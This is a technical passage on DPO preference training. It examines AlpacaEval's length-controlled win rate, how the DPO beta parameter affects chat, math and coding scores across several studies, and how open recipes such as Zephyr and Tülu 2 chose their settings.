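A benchmark can also correct for length after training. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate for this purpose. The correction uses data that AlpacaEval 2 already has for each of its 805 prompts: two answers, their lengths, and the judge's probability of preferring the tested model's answer.

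The method first fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on prompt $x$ from three terms:

$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_m\tanh\big(\Delta/s\big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the tested model and the baseline. The first term measures how good the model is overall. In the second, $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\phi_m$ measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length for this model. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so going from one standard deviation to two has much less effect than going from zero to one. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, which accounts for some prompts suiting the baseline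 better than others.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a model therefore doesn't change the existing scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted preferences over the 805 prompts.

Correcting for length can raise a score as well as lower it. Suppose the model and instruction terms for a prompt sum to −1.5, and the model's short answer contributes a length term of −0.3. The regression predicts a 14% chance of winning with the length term and 18% without it. On the March 2024 leaderboard, the correction raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 15.8% to 30.2%, because its answers were just over half as long as the baseline's. It lowered Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model, whose answers were 28% longer than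 the baseline's, from 34.9% to 30.0%.

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues gave the same models three kinds of instruction: to be concise, to answer with as much detail as possible, or nothing about length. These are the win rates, in percent, for three of the models:

| Model | Win rate | Concise | No instruction | Detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
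| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline, and instructing it to write more made it beat its own ordinary answers 64% of the time. Length control removed almost all of that advantage. Averaged over the models, the standard deviation across the three instructions fell from about 25% of the win rate to 10%.

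The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points when instructed to give detailed answers instead of concise ones. Some of that gain may reflect better quality, since a very short answer can omit something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports a similar result for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. A gain of a few points can therefore still come from length, even after the correction.

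Length control also brought AlpacaEval closer to human judgments. Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of 38 models with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers to their own prompts. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this increase is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

One way to game the length-controlled win rate is to cut an answer to a few characters wherever it isn't clearly better than the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to brevity and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled one 25.9%. They added a weak penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which lowered the length-controlled win rate of the shortened answers to 12.2% and barely changed the scores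 of ordinary models.

Raw and length-controlled win rates can move in opposite directions after DPO. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Llama 2 70B Chat's answers averaged 296 words before training on the OpenAssistant pairs at beta 0.1 and 218 words afterwards. Its raw win rate fell from 14.7% to 12.6%, while its length-controlled rate rose from 13.9% to 23.3%. The training included fine-tuning on the chosen answers before DPO, so DPO may not account for all of the shortening. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained about 3 points on both measures while its average length barely changed, from 303 words to 308, so a model that already writes long answers can score better without making them longer.

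### Both win rates across a beta sweep

The sweep in *LSC-DPO* used Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Each run lasted one epoch, with the AdamW optimizer, batches of 128 pairs and a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, and only beta changed between runs. The last column of the table, calculated from the two win rates, shows how much the odds of winning increase when the regression removes the effect of length.

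| Beta | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Increase in odds from length control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model, no DPO | 3.7 | 6.8 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 10.4 | 39% |
| 0.01 | 17.7 | 19.2 | 10% |

When beta falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the length-controlled gain is 88% of the raw gain in percentage points. The gain can also reasonably be measured in log odds, the scale the regression uses. The raw odds of winning grew by a factor of 3.5 and the length-controlled odds by a factor of 2.5, so on that scale the length-controlled gain is 73% of the raw gain. Most of the gain remains on either scale after controlling for length, but length plays a larger part than the percentage-point comparison suggests.

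The standard error of each win rate is 1.0 to 1.2 points, so the length-controlled gain of 10.5 points is at least six times its standard error. The differences among betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 are mostly small enough to be noise. At 0.8, DPO did no better than the SFT model on either measure. These standard errors reflect only the choice of prompts, and retraining with a different random seed could also shift the scores.

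*LSC-DPO* reports no answer lengths, but the raw and length-controlled win rates give some indication of them. The length-controlled rate is higher at every beta, which normally happens when a model's answers are shorter than the baseline's. The gap between the two rates shrinks as beta falls, so the low-beta model probably wrote longer answers, close in length to GPT-4 Turbo's. In this sweep, longer answers therefore seem to have helped by removing a disadvantage for brevity, and the low-beta model doesn't appear to have won by writing more than GPT-4 Turbo.

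It is quite possible that the regression missed a length effect of a few points, but unlikely that it missed one large enough to explain the remaining 10.5 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a useful comparison because its length-controlled rate of 19.3% is close to that of the beta 0.01 model. When Dubois and colleagues instructed it to give as much detail as possible, its rate rose by 2.7 points over the standard prompt, and the whole range from concise to detailed was 6.2 points.

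The result comes from one model family, one dataset and one learning rate. At a higher learning rate, the model trained with beta 0.1 might have moved further from its reference and closed part of the gap. The SFT model also wrote short answers. If it had already written as much as GPT-4 Turbo, the judge would have rewarded further lengthening less, and the share of the gain that remains after controlling for length could be quite different.

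Other runs provide some support. In the same study, DPO on Qwen3 8B raised the length-controlled rate by 8.7 points over the SFT model and the raw rate by 8.3, though the study reports only one plain DPO setting for that model. Methods that adjust beta during training kept between 67% and 92% of their raw gains after length control when they started from 0.01 instead of 0.1. Park and colleagues, using a different model, different data and no regression, also found that lower betas gave longer answers and that much of the low-beta advantage remained at equal length. The earlier finding by Rafailov and colleagues that length explains less of the log-ratio at low betas also fits, but the arithmetical reason given above makes it weaker support.

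Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *AlphaPO* that a larger KL divergence from the reference model doesn't necessarily bring a higher length-controlled win rate, either. They tracked both while training Mistral and Llama 3 models with SimPO and their own variant of it, and the divergence rose and then leveled off. They didn't vary DPO's beta, so this is only indirect evidence about its effect.

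For models of about 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback from a similar SFT model, most of the chat gain from a low beta will probably remain after controlling for answer length. The 88% figure may not hold for other data or much larger models.

### What the correction leaves in the score

The regression removes only what varies with length from one prompt to the next. It has no term for formatting, so if a model starts to use headings and bullet points in every answer, most of the judge's preference for them ends up in the model term and counts as quality. The same is true of a warmer or more confident tone, or phrasing that resembles the judge's own. Dubois and colleagues identify the judge's preferences for lists and for its own outputs as known biases and say that the regression could include other features, but the published correction includes only length.

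In a small test of self-preference, Mistral Large won 32.7% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, and 45.5% when Mistral Large judged itself. Mistral Large also gave the other models higher win rates, so only part of the increase is self-preference. The order of the five models was the same under all three judges. This is reassuring for a leaderboard of very different models, but less so for a beta sweep on UltraFeedback, where the same model moves step by step toward the preferences of GPT-4, which is closely related to the judge.

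*LSC-DPO* scored Llama 3 8B models released by the SimPO project on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4.1 as the judge because OpenAI had retired the original one. The SFT model scored 26.4% and the DPO model 16.3%. On a later set of harder prompts, they scored 9.2% and 2.3%. Every preference-trained model did worse than the SFT model, although the same models had beaten it on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

Arena-Hard's prompts are more technical than AlpacaEval's, so the judge may not be the whole explanation. Gorbatovski and colleagues' DPO models, described in the previous section, improved greatly on Arena-Hard. But the reversal gives reason to doubt that a length-controlled gain from one judge would appear with every other judge. Scoring the models from a beta sweep with two judges from different families would test this and take little compute compared with the training.

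The correction also doesn't check facts. In an example from Park and colleagues, a user asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul rental truck. The SFT model answered "No." Ordinary DPO at beta 0.1 produced a rambling paragraph that ended with the environmental benefits of less plastic packaging. The length-penalized model wrote two sentences, which included a requirement of 2.5 years' driving experience that it almost certainly made up. GPT-4 still rated this answer above the one in the dataset. The example shows that a judge can prefer a short answer that is wrong, but it can't show how often this happens, because Park and colleagues chose their examples to show wins for the penalty.

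### Length control and lost ability

Whether the chat gain survives length control is a separate question from whether a low beta damages math, coding or knowledge. The length-controlled win rate uses only the judge's preferences on AlpacaEval's prompts, so two models could have the same win rate even if one of them could no longer solve GSM8K problems. Length control also cannot correct a loss on a benchmark with an answer key, because no judge scores it.

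In *LSC-DPO*'s comparison on Llama 3 8B, Park and colleagues' length-penalized DPO had practically the same length-controlled win rate as plain DPO (19.5% against 19.2%) but a much lower GSM8K score. It scored 39.6%, almost ten points below the SFT model's 49.2%, while plain DPO did not lower the score at all.

One possible reason is that word problems require the model to write out its steps, and a penalty on every token discourages that. The MMLU score hardly changed (62.4%, compared with 62.5% for the SFT model), which fits this explanation, because multiple-choice questions usually need no written reasoning. But with the same penalty, Qwen3 8B's GSM8K score rose from 82.2% to 84.2%. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* reports that its own correction shortened answers by 10% to 40% and improved reasoning in particular. Shorter answers don't necessarily reduce math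 ability, but a developer who adds a length penalty to a low-beta run should measure GSM8K before and after.

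## What happens to math, coding and knowledge scores across beta

The *LSC-DPO* run at beta 0.01 raised Llama 3 8B's chat scores without lowering its GSM8K score. This is evidence against the simplest form of the claim that a low beta erodes ability, but it covers only one math benchmark at one beta. A proper test needs several betas, the SFT model's scores on the same benchmarks, and a chat score from the same runs. Hardly any study has all three, and the one with the most benchmarks has no chat score.

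### One sweep on two models

Leng and colleagues ran the broadest beta sweep. They reported the SFT baseline but did not measure a chat win rate. They used length-normalized DPO at beta values of 2, 5, 10 and 15, with a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶ and one epoch of 1,139 steps. They started from two SFT models, one based on Google's Gemma 3 4B and the other on Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A pool of sixteen models wrote the answers, and a reward model scored them. Each preference pair contained a random answer from the eight best and a random one from the eight worst.

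These are the scores at the end of training, in percent. The overall average covers 13 benchmarks for Gemma and 15 for Olmo. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more thorough tests.

| Model and setting | Overall average | Math average | MMLU-Pro | HumanEval+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4B, SFT model | 27.9 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| Beta 2, no NLL term | 24.1 | 10.8 | 31.9 | 28.2 |
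| Beta 2 | 31.3 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 56.5 |
| Beta 5 | 32.4 | 21.8 | 34.5 | 58.4 |
| Beta 10 | 32.8 | 21.4 | 36.7 | 57.5 |
| Beta 15 | about 32 | 20.3 | 36.0 | 56.3 |
| Olmo 7B, SFT model | 39.0 | 32.0 | 45.6 | 73.9 |
| Beta 2, no NLL term | 45.6 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 68.6 |
| Beta 2 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 51.5 | 74.5 |
| Beta 5 | 46.3 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 72.3 |
| Beta 10 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 51.3 | 76.3 |
| Beta 15 | 43.0 | 37.7 | 50.8 | 76.8 |

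With the NLL term, every run's average score was higher than its SFT model's. On Gemma, the average at beta 2, the lowest setting, was 1.5 points below the average at beta 10. This fits the claim about low beta, but math and coding contributed almost nothing to the gap. The math averages were practically equal, and the HumanEval+ scores differed by one point, which is less than two of its 164 problems. Most of the gap came from MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge; IFEval, which tests instruction following (59.5% at beta 2, 66.7% at beta 10); and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which this model scored close to random guessing. The IFEval score at beta 2 was also 3 points below the SFT model's 62.5%.

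On Olmo, the lowest beta gave the best model. The math average was more than 8 points lower at beta 15 than at beta 2. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, Olmo solved 7.5% of problems before DPO, 23.7% after DPO at beta 2, and 14.8% after DPO at beta 15. MMLU-Pro scores hardly changed across the sweep.

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning puzzles, exaggerates the decline in Olmo's overall average. Olmo's BBH score fell from 71.6% at beta 2 to 51.3% at beta 5, then stayed near 50% at higher betas. Without BBH, the average still falls with each increase in beta, from 46.6 to 45.9, 43.9 and 42.5, and math accounts for most of that decline.

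Olmo probably gained from a low beta because many of the chosen answers came from stronger models, including one with 120 billion parameters. If those answers contain better mathematics than the SFT model can write, a model that moves further from its reference has more opportunity to learn it. Leng and colleagues didn't test this explanation or isolate why Gemma responded differently. Gemma is the smaller model, and Rafailov and colleagues found that low betas work less well for small models, but Gemma and Olmo also differ in family and starting ability.

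The difference between the models also appeared when Leng and colleagues repeated the sweep with four losses that compare several good and bad answers at once, instead of a single pair. With the NLL term, Gemma finished highest at beta 15 under all four. Olmo finished highest at beta 2 or 5 under three of them, and did better at 10 and 15 under the fourth.

When converted to the standard DPO scale, all the beta values in the sweep would be considered low, and none is equivalent to 0.1 for answers of ordinary length. The sweep can therefore show which low beta suited each model, but not how a typical low value compares with a typical high one.

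### Removing the NLL term

With beta at 2 and no NLL term, Gemma's overall average fell to 24.1, below the SFT model's 27.9, and its score on MATH500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, fell from 35.6% to 26.0%. This looks like the loss of ability that people attribute to a low beta.

However, Leng and colleagues report no Gemma run without the NLL term at a beta above 2, so the published runs can't show whether the missing term caused the collapse by itself or only in combination with a low beta. A run without the term at beta 10 would collapse in the first case and keep its scores in the second. Olmo lacks the same comparison, but its one run without the term, also at beta 2, finished 6.6 points above the SFT model on average. Training with a low beta and no NLL term therefore doesn't make every model collapse, even with the same data, learning rate and number of steps.

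In Gemma's failed run, some scores fell much more than others. The math average nearly halved, and so did the score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles (from 15.6% to 7.9%). MMLU-Pro stayed level, and AGIEval, which uses questions from standardized exams, fell by less than a point. The model seems to have kept its knowledge but lost much of its ability to complete long solutions.

Olmo showed a small change of the same kind. After DPO without the NLL term, its HumanEval+ score was 5 points below the SFT model's, while its math average had risen by almost 11. A developer who checked only one of these scores would have missed either the coding loss or the math gain.

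Results at a given beta also depended on training time, at least for the losses that compare several answers at once. With one of these losses, at beta 2 and without the NLL term, Olmo scored 79.0% on MATH500 after 300 steps, above the SFT model's 69.4%, but only 10.2% by the end of the epoch. The other three such losses also produced good models early on, but their overall averages were between 2 and 9 by the end.

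The NLL term also gives the model extra training on good answers, which could raise scores by itself. Leng and colleagues trained a comparison model on only the good answers, which gives a rough estimate of this effect. Gemma's average rose from 27.9 to 29.8. Adding the NLL term to DPO at beta 2 raised the average by 7.2 points, so the extra training probably explains only part of the benefit. On HumanEval+, though, the comparison model scored 56.8%, as high as most of the DPO runs, so the large coding gain in Gemma's rows is weak evidence about the effect of beta or DPO.

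### Sweeps on the standard scale

An online variant of DPO provides the only sweep here with math, knowledge and a chat score from the same runs. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a Llama 3 SFT model with 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote two answers to each prompt and a preference model picked the better one. Their method, DEPO, adds a bonus to the DPO loss that encourages kinds of answers that earlier comparisons had covered poorly. They tried three betas, with these results after the last round:

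| Beta | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | Chat win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | 71.8 | 62.6 | |
| 0.1 | 77.3 | 63.1 | 92.3 |
| 0.03 | 78.4 | 63.2 | 92.8 |
| 0.01 | 77.8 | 63.1 | 92.1 |

The middle value did best on all three measures, but the differences are too small to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a moderate beta gives the best trade-off, while a higher one restricts the model and a lower one makes its gains less stable. The GSM8K scores span 1.1 points, which is about one standard error for a test of 1,319 problems, and the MMLU scores span less than 0.2 points. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 caused no visible loss on either benchmark, and every setting beat the SFT model on GSM8K by at least 5 points.

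The win rates in the chat column are probably inflated at every setting, because the judge is the same preference model that chose the better answers during training, even though the prompts come from AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues report the usual AlpacaEval 2 score only at beta 0.03, where it rose from 10.2% to 41.6% and math improved too. They also changed the weight of the exploration bonus along with beta, to keep the product of the two constant, so the runs don't strictly isolate the effect of beta. Ordinary DPO reached 77.4% on GSM8K over the same three rounds, so the bonus isn't what protected that score.

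An older study found that coding scores similarly changed little with beta. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Code Llama 13B on APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases. The SFT model wrote five programs for each problem, and the test cases determined which were correct. If all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset became the chosen answer. The trained model solved 12.56% of test problems in at least one of five attempts at beta 0.05, 12.0% at 0.1 and 12.32% at 0.2.

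Xu and colleagues give the SFT model's score only by difficulty level. Weighting the levels by their number of problems gives an overall score of about 12.7%, and the same weighting reproduces the 12.0% for DPO at beta 0.1. So none of the three betas improved coding or harmed it much. In a separate sweep over the same values, they trained a Llama model on the Anthropic HH dialogues and scored its replies with a reward model. The scores were 0.609, 0.611 and 0.597, against 0.532 for an SFT model. Because the coding and dialogue results come from different models, they can't show whether one model would improve at one while getting worse at the other. The lowest beta tested, 0.05, was also above the range where the chat gains in *LSC-DPO* were largest.

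A beta of 0.1 isn't necessarily safe, despite the flat line on APPS. On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, Xu and colleagues used DPO with that value to train Code Llama 34B on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. The SFT model had solved 15.2% of the test problems with ten submissions allowed per problem. The DPO model solved none, and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments of code. PPO, which learned directly from the test results, reached 22.4% from the same SFT model. A beta set too low, the usual cause in the folk account, did not cause DPO's failure here.

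People often worry about math because of the 2024 paper that introduced SimPO. Its developers tuned DPO over beta values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and their benchmark results include the SFT models and chat scores. After DPO, MMLU stayed close to the SFT score, while GSM8K often fell. But they report these benchmarks for only one DPO model in each set-up, so the results don't show whether a higher beta would have preserved more math. The *LSC-DPO* run shows that training on chat preferences doesn't always lower GSM8K.

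Changes in scores also differ by task when beta is not the variable being tested. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) evaluated DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks, including MT-Bench, and compared different starting models and amounts of training data. Mathematical problem-solving improved, but complex reasoning improved little. Truthfulness improved when training started from an instruction-tuned model. These differences are a reason to distrust any single "capability" score, though they are not evidence about beta. A beta sweep could show a gain or a loss depending on how many math benchmarks went into the average.

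### Log-probability probes

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports much more dramatic effects of beta, including sudden changes in logical ability and damage that lowering beta afterwards doesn't undo. It tests thirteen beta values from 0.0005 to 0.1 on the Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 base models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Each run trained small adapter matrices on only 800 pairs, in 200 steps of four pairs. The result tables have no scores for the models before DPO training, and the paper has no chat measure.

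Pollanen treats a higher beta as stronger "alignment pressure", meaning that the preferences push the model harder. This is the opposite of the usual reading, in which a higher beta holds the model closer to its reference. Beta does multiply the gradient, but the paper's runs used AdamW, which cancels most of that effect. The paper's warnings about high pressure are therefore about high beta, and they don't support the claim that a low beta erodes ability.

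Most of the results come from fourteen probes. Each probe measures a margin, which is how much more probability per token a model gives to a correct answer than to an incorrect one. This differs from benchmark accuracy because the model never has to find an answer, write out its reasoning or finish a solution. A margin can also double without changing which answer the model would choose.

On Mistral, the average margin on three logic probes was −0.40 at beta 0.0005, 0.16 at 0.008, 0.04 at 0.010, 0.15 at 0.012, and −0.38 at 0.1. Pollanen describes this as a narrow band in which logical ability appears. However, the margin at 0.009, inside the band, was −0.06, and five runs at beta 0.006 that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13. With so few probes and so much variation between seeds, such a band could easily appear by chance. Margins on the three arithmetic probes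 stayed between 2.3 and 2.8 across the whole sweep.

Pollanen also tested whether training first at a higher beta affects the result. Five models trained for 200 steps at beta 0.01, and five others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. The average logic margin was +0.29 for the first group and −0.12 for the second (p = 0.032). Pollanen interprets the difference as lasting damage from the higher beta. But the second group also trained for twice as many steps, and no comparison group trained for 400 steps at 0.01. The extra steps could have caused the whole difference, especially since Leng and colleagues saw models collapse late in training at a constant beta.

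The Mistral sweep also measured GSM8K accuracy, which peaked at beta 0.02. Pollanen takes this as a sign that damage to reasoning can fail to show up in a benchmark score, and says the logic margins were strongly negative at that point. But the paper's table gives the margin at beta 0.02 as −0.02, which is practically zero. The GSM8K result is more useful for choosing beta, though it comes from single runs with very little training.

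### What causes the losses

Neither a low beta nor a high one reliably lowers these scores, so when a score drops, the cause matters more than the value of beta. The main possible causes are that the chosen answers become less probable, that the model drifts toward answers the preference pairs never covered, or that its answers change format and the grading script can't parse them.

The explanation with the best experimental support is that the probability of chosen answers falls. Leng and colleagues tracked the chosen answers' implicit reward on Olmo at beta 2 for the four losses that use several answers. The reward dropped sharply in the runs without the NLL term, which ended in collapse, and far less in the runs with it, where the models kept their abilities. The NLL term also helped, though less, in a separate experiment at beta 5, where Qwen3 4B trained on its own correct and incorrect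 math solutions. There it raised the model's best math average under DPO from 43.5 to 45.7.

However, Leng and colleagues published no such measurement for DPO on single pairs, so for Gemma's failed run this cause is an inference. A fall in probability also isn't always harmful. In the summarization experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the chosen answers were already becoming less likely while the win rate was still rising. A small fall may be an ordinary by-product of learning, while a large one may mean that the model can no longer write anything like a good solution. Nobody has yet established how large a fall must be to signal this problem, or how that threshold depends on beta.

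Drift is the second candidate. As the example from Rafailov and colleagues showed, the DPO loss can be at its lowest while nearly all the probability goes to an answer that nobody rated. Xu and colleagues use a similar example that shows why this can happen at any beta. The reference model writes two answers half the time each and never writes a third, and the data contain a single pair in which the first answer beats the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for the first and second answers, the DPO loss is

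$$\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

For every positive beta, the DPO loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever the rejected answer's probability $b$ is zero and the preferred answer's probability $a$ isn't. A third answer, to which the reference model gives zero probability, can then take almost any share of the probability. PPO's explicit KL penalty would keep that answer's probability at zero.

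Their experiments with language models suggest that drift lowers scores most when the preference pairs differ from what the reference model would write. On APPS, DPO scored 0.24% with the pretrained Code Llama 13B as the reference and 12.8% with the SFT version, which had already learned to write similar programs. PPO's scores differed far less, at 13.8% and 15.1% respectively. The CodeContest failure fits this pattern, because all the programs in its pairs came from the dataset rather than from the model.

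Zhang and colleagues obtained a much better result when they ran three rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, using pairs of programs that the model wrote itself. They used test cases to determine which program in each pair was better. The model's score on medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, rose from 3.8% to 14.5%. The comparison with Xu and colleagues is only suggestive, because the models, problems and training schedules all differ. But it is hard to explain the gap between the two results by beta alone.

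The drift described so far was on the task the pairs covered. The usual worry about low beta is instead that training on chat preferences will damage math because there are no math pairs to prevent it. This is plausible, since all prompts share the same weights, but there is little direct evidence. None of these studies held beta fixed and compared training with and without math pairs. The closest evidence comes from Leng and colleagues' results for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo. At beta 2, DPO raised its overall average from 47.3 to 56.0 but lowered its ZebraLogic score from 30.0% to 17.7%. Training only on good answers left that score at 28%, so the comparison with bad answers seems to have caused the drop. We can't tell whether a lack of logic puzzles in the pairs was the reason without knowing how many they contained.

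The evidence for broken answer extraction is circumstantial but fairly strong in one case. Across every loss and beta that Leng and colleagues tried with the NLL term, Olmo 7B's BBH scores lie either between 40% and 54% or between 65% and 75%. Reasoning ability is unlikely to jump between those ranges while other reasoning scores change by only a few points, but a change in how the model presents its final answer could easily cause such a jump. Gemma's HumanEval+ score may be another example, since it rose by 24 points after training on good answers alone, while its LiveCodeBench score rose by about one. Pollanen found that Mistral scored exactly zero on GSM8K at beta 0.002 and excluded that point from the analysis as an evaluation failure.

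Answer extraction errors don't explain all of the score drops. Xu and colleagues found code in the failed CodeContest outputs that would have failed under any grading script. For the other drops, nobody has published a comparison of the same outputs under a strict and a lenient grading script. This comparison would require no further training and would distinguish a model that can't solve a problem from one that writes the right answer in the wrong place.

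## How open recipes set beta, from Zephyr to Olmo 3

Many people who train a model with DPO copy the settings of a released model that did well instead of running a beta sweep. The two best-known values are 0.1 on the standard scale, from Zephyr in 2023, and 5 on the length-normalized scale, from Tülu 3 in 2024. How much to trust either value depends on whether its developers tried others and which scores they used to compare them.

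### Zephyr

Hugging Face trained Zephyr from Mistral 7B in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, which has four rated answers to each prompt (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). Tunstall and colleagues used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They preferred a random answer to the worst one because it made the pairs more varied and the two answers in each pair harder to tell apart.

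The Zephyr team used standard DPO with a beta of 0.1, a peak learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, batches of 32 pairs and three epochs. Of these settings, they report varying only the number of epochs. They used MT-Bench to compare different numbers of SFT and DPO epochs, and got the best result from one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO. The paper reports no run at another beta, although most runs took only two to four hours on 16 GPUs. Hugging Face scanned beta on the same SFT model a few months later.

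The final model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and won 90.60% of AlpacaEval 1 comparisons. In a separate experiment, one epoch of DPO raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00, but the AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 85.65% to 86.07%, an increase well within the standard error of 1.2 points.

Copying Zephyr's beta without its number of updates may give a model that has barely changed. Zephyr's run had about twelve times as many updates as the runs in *LSC-DPO*, with the same preference dataset and learning rate. It could therefore move much further from its reference model than the beta 0.1 model in that study, which scored only slightly better than its SFT model.

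After the first epoch of DPO, Zephyr ranked nearly all of its training pairs correctly, which normally suggests that a model has memorized its data. Tunstall and colleagues were surprised that this didn't hurt its scores on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval. But when the SFT model had trained for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the chat model worse. These differences are small, and the experiment tracked only chat scores, so the extra epochs may still have hurt math or coding.

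The paper also claims that DPO improves performance on academic tasks, based on a comparison with other chat models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Zephyr did better than the other 7-billion-parameter models and scored 61.44% on MMLU. But the comparison omits Zephyr's SFT model, so readers can't calculate how much of that model's capability Zephyr retained after DPO. Several of the competitors also started from different base models, and none of the four benchmarks tests coding or written solutions to math problems.

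### Conflicting reports of Zephyr's beta

Zephyr's beta may not have been 0.1. The Zephyr and Tülu 2 papers both report that value, but Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped build Tülu 2, write in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that the Zephyr paper suggested a beta of 0.01 and that Tülu 2 followed its settings.

A Hugging Face discussion titled *Question* also points to the lower value. The user eengad asked whether a small Gemma model trained on the Zephyr recipe had used a beta of 0.1. Someone replied that it had used 0.01, the value in the "original recipe", and linked to Zephyr's configuration file in Hugging Face's public code. Developers often edit such files after a release, so the file doesn't prove which value the released model used.

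The discrepancy matters because most of the chat gain in *LSC-DPO* came between betas of 0.1 and 0.01. If the released Zephyr used 0.01, its beta was low, not moderate as people usually assume. The papers remain the more direct evidence, but they are too weak to justify 0.1 as a default.

### Tülu 2

The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 2 on Llama 2. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on about 326,000 examples, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. They list the same settings as Zephyr: beta 0.1, learning rate 5×10⁻⁷, batches of 32 and three epochs.

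Nathan Lambert, who worked on both models, explains in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that the team copied the settings for the 70-billion-parameter model directly from Zephyr. That run was their first at that size to converge, and they had no time for further experiments before the release. Lambert thinks a low learning rate was a large part of why DPO finally worked. The AlpacaEval win rate rose by about 5 points in the first epoch and 4 in the second, but barely changed in the third, which the team kept "for mostly vibes reasons".

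Unlike the Zephyr paper, the Tülu 2 paper compares each model with its own SFT model. The arrows in this table run from the score before DPO to the score after it:

| Measure | 7B | 13B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 1 raw win rate (%) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| Average AlpacaEval answer length (characters) | 1,248 → 1,437 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 1,011 → 1,414 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
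| MMLU (%) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts (%) | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| BBH (%) | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| TydiQA (F1) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

AlpacaEval rose by 8 to 11 points at every size, while knowledge and coding scores hardly changed. The GSM8K changes are probably noise. Every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 problems. A score near 50% on a sample that size has a standard error of 3.5 points.

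The judge's average grades for MT-Bench's math and coding conversations both fell at all three model sizes. The math average dropped from 3.30 to 2.35 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 3.75 to 2.95 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Each average comes from only 20 grades, so no single drop means much, but a drop in all six averages suggests some loss. The answer-key scores for GSM8K and HumanEval don't confirm it.

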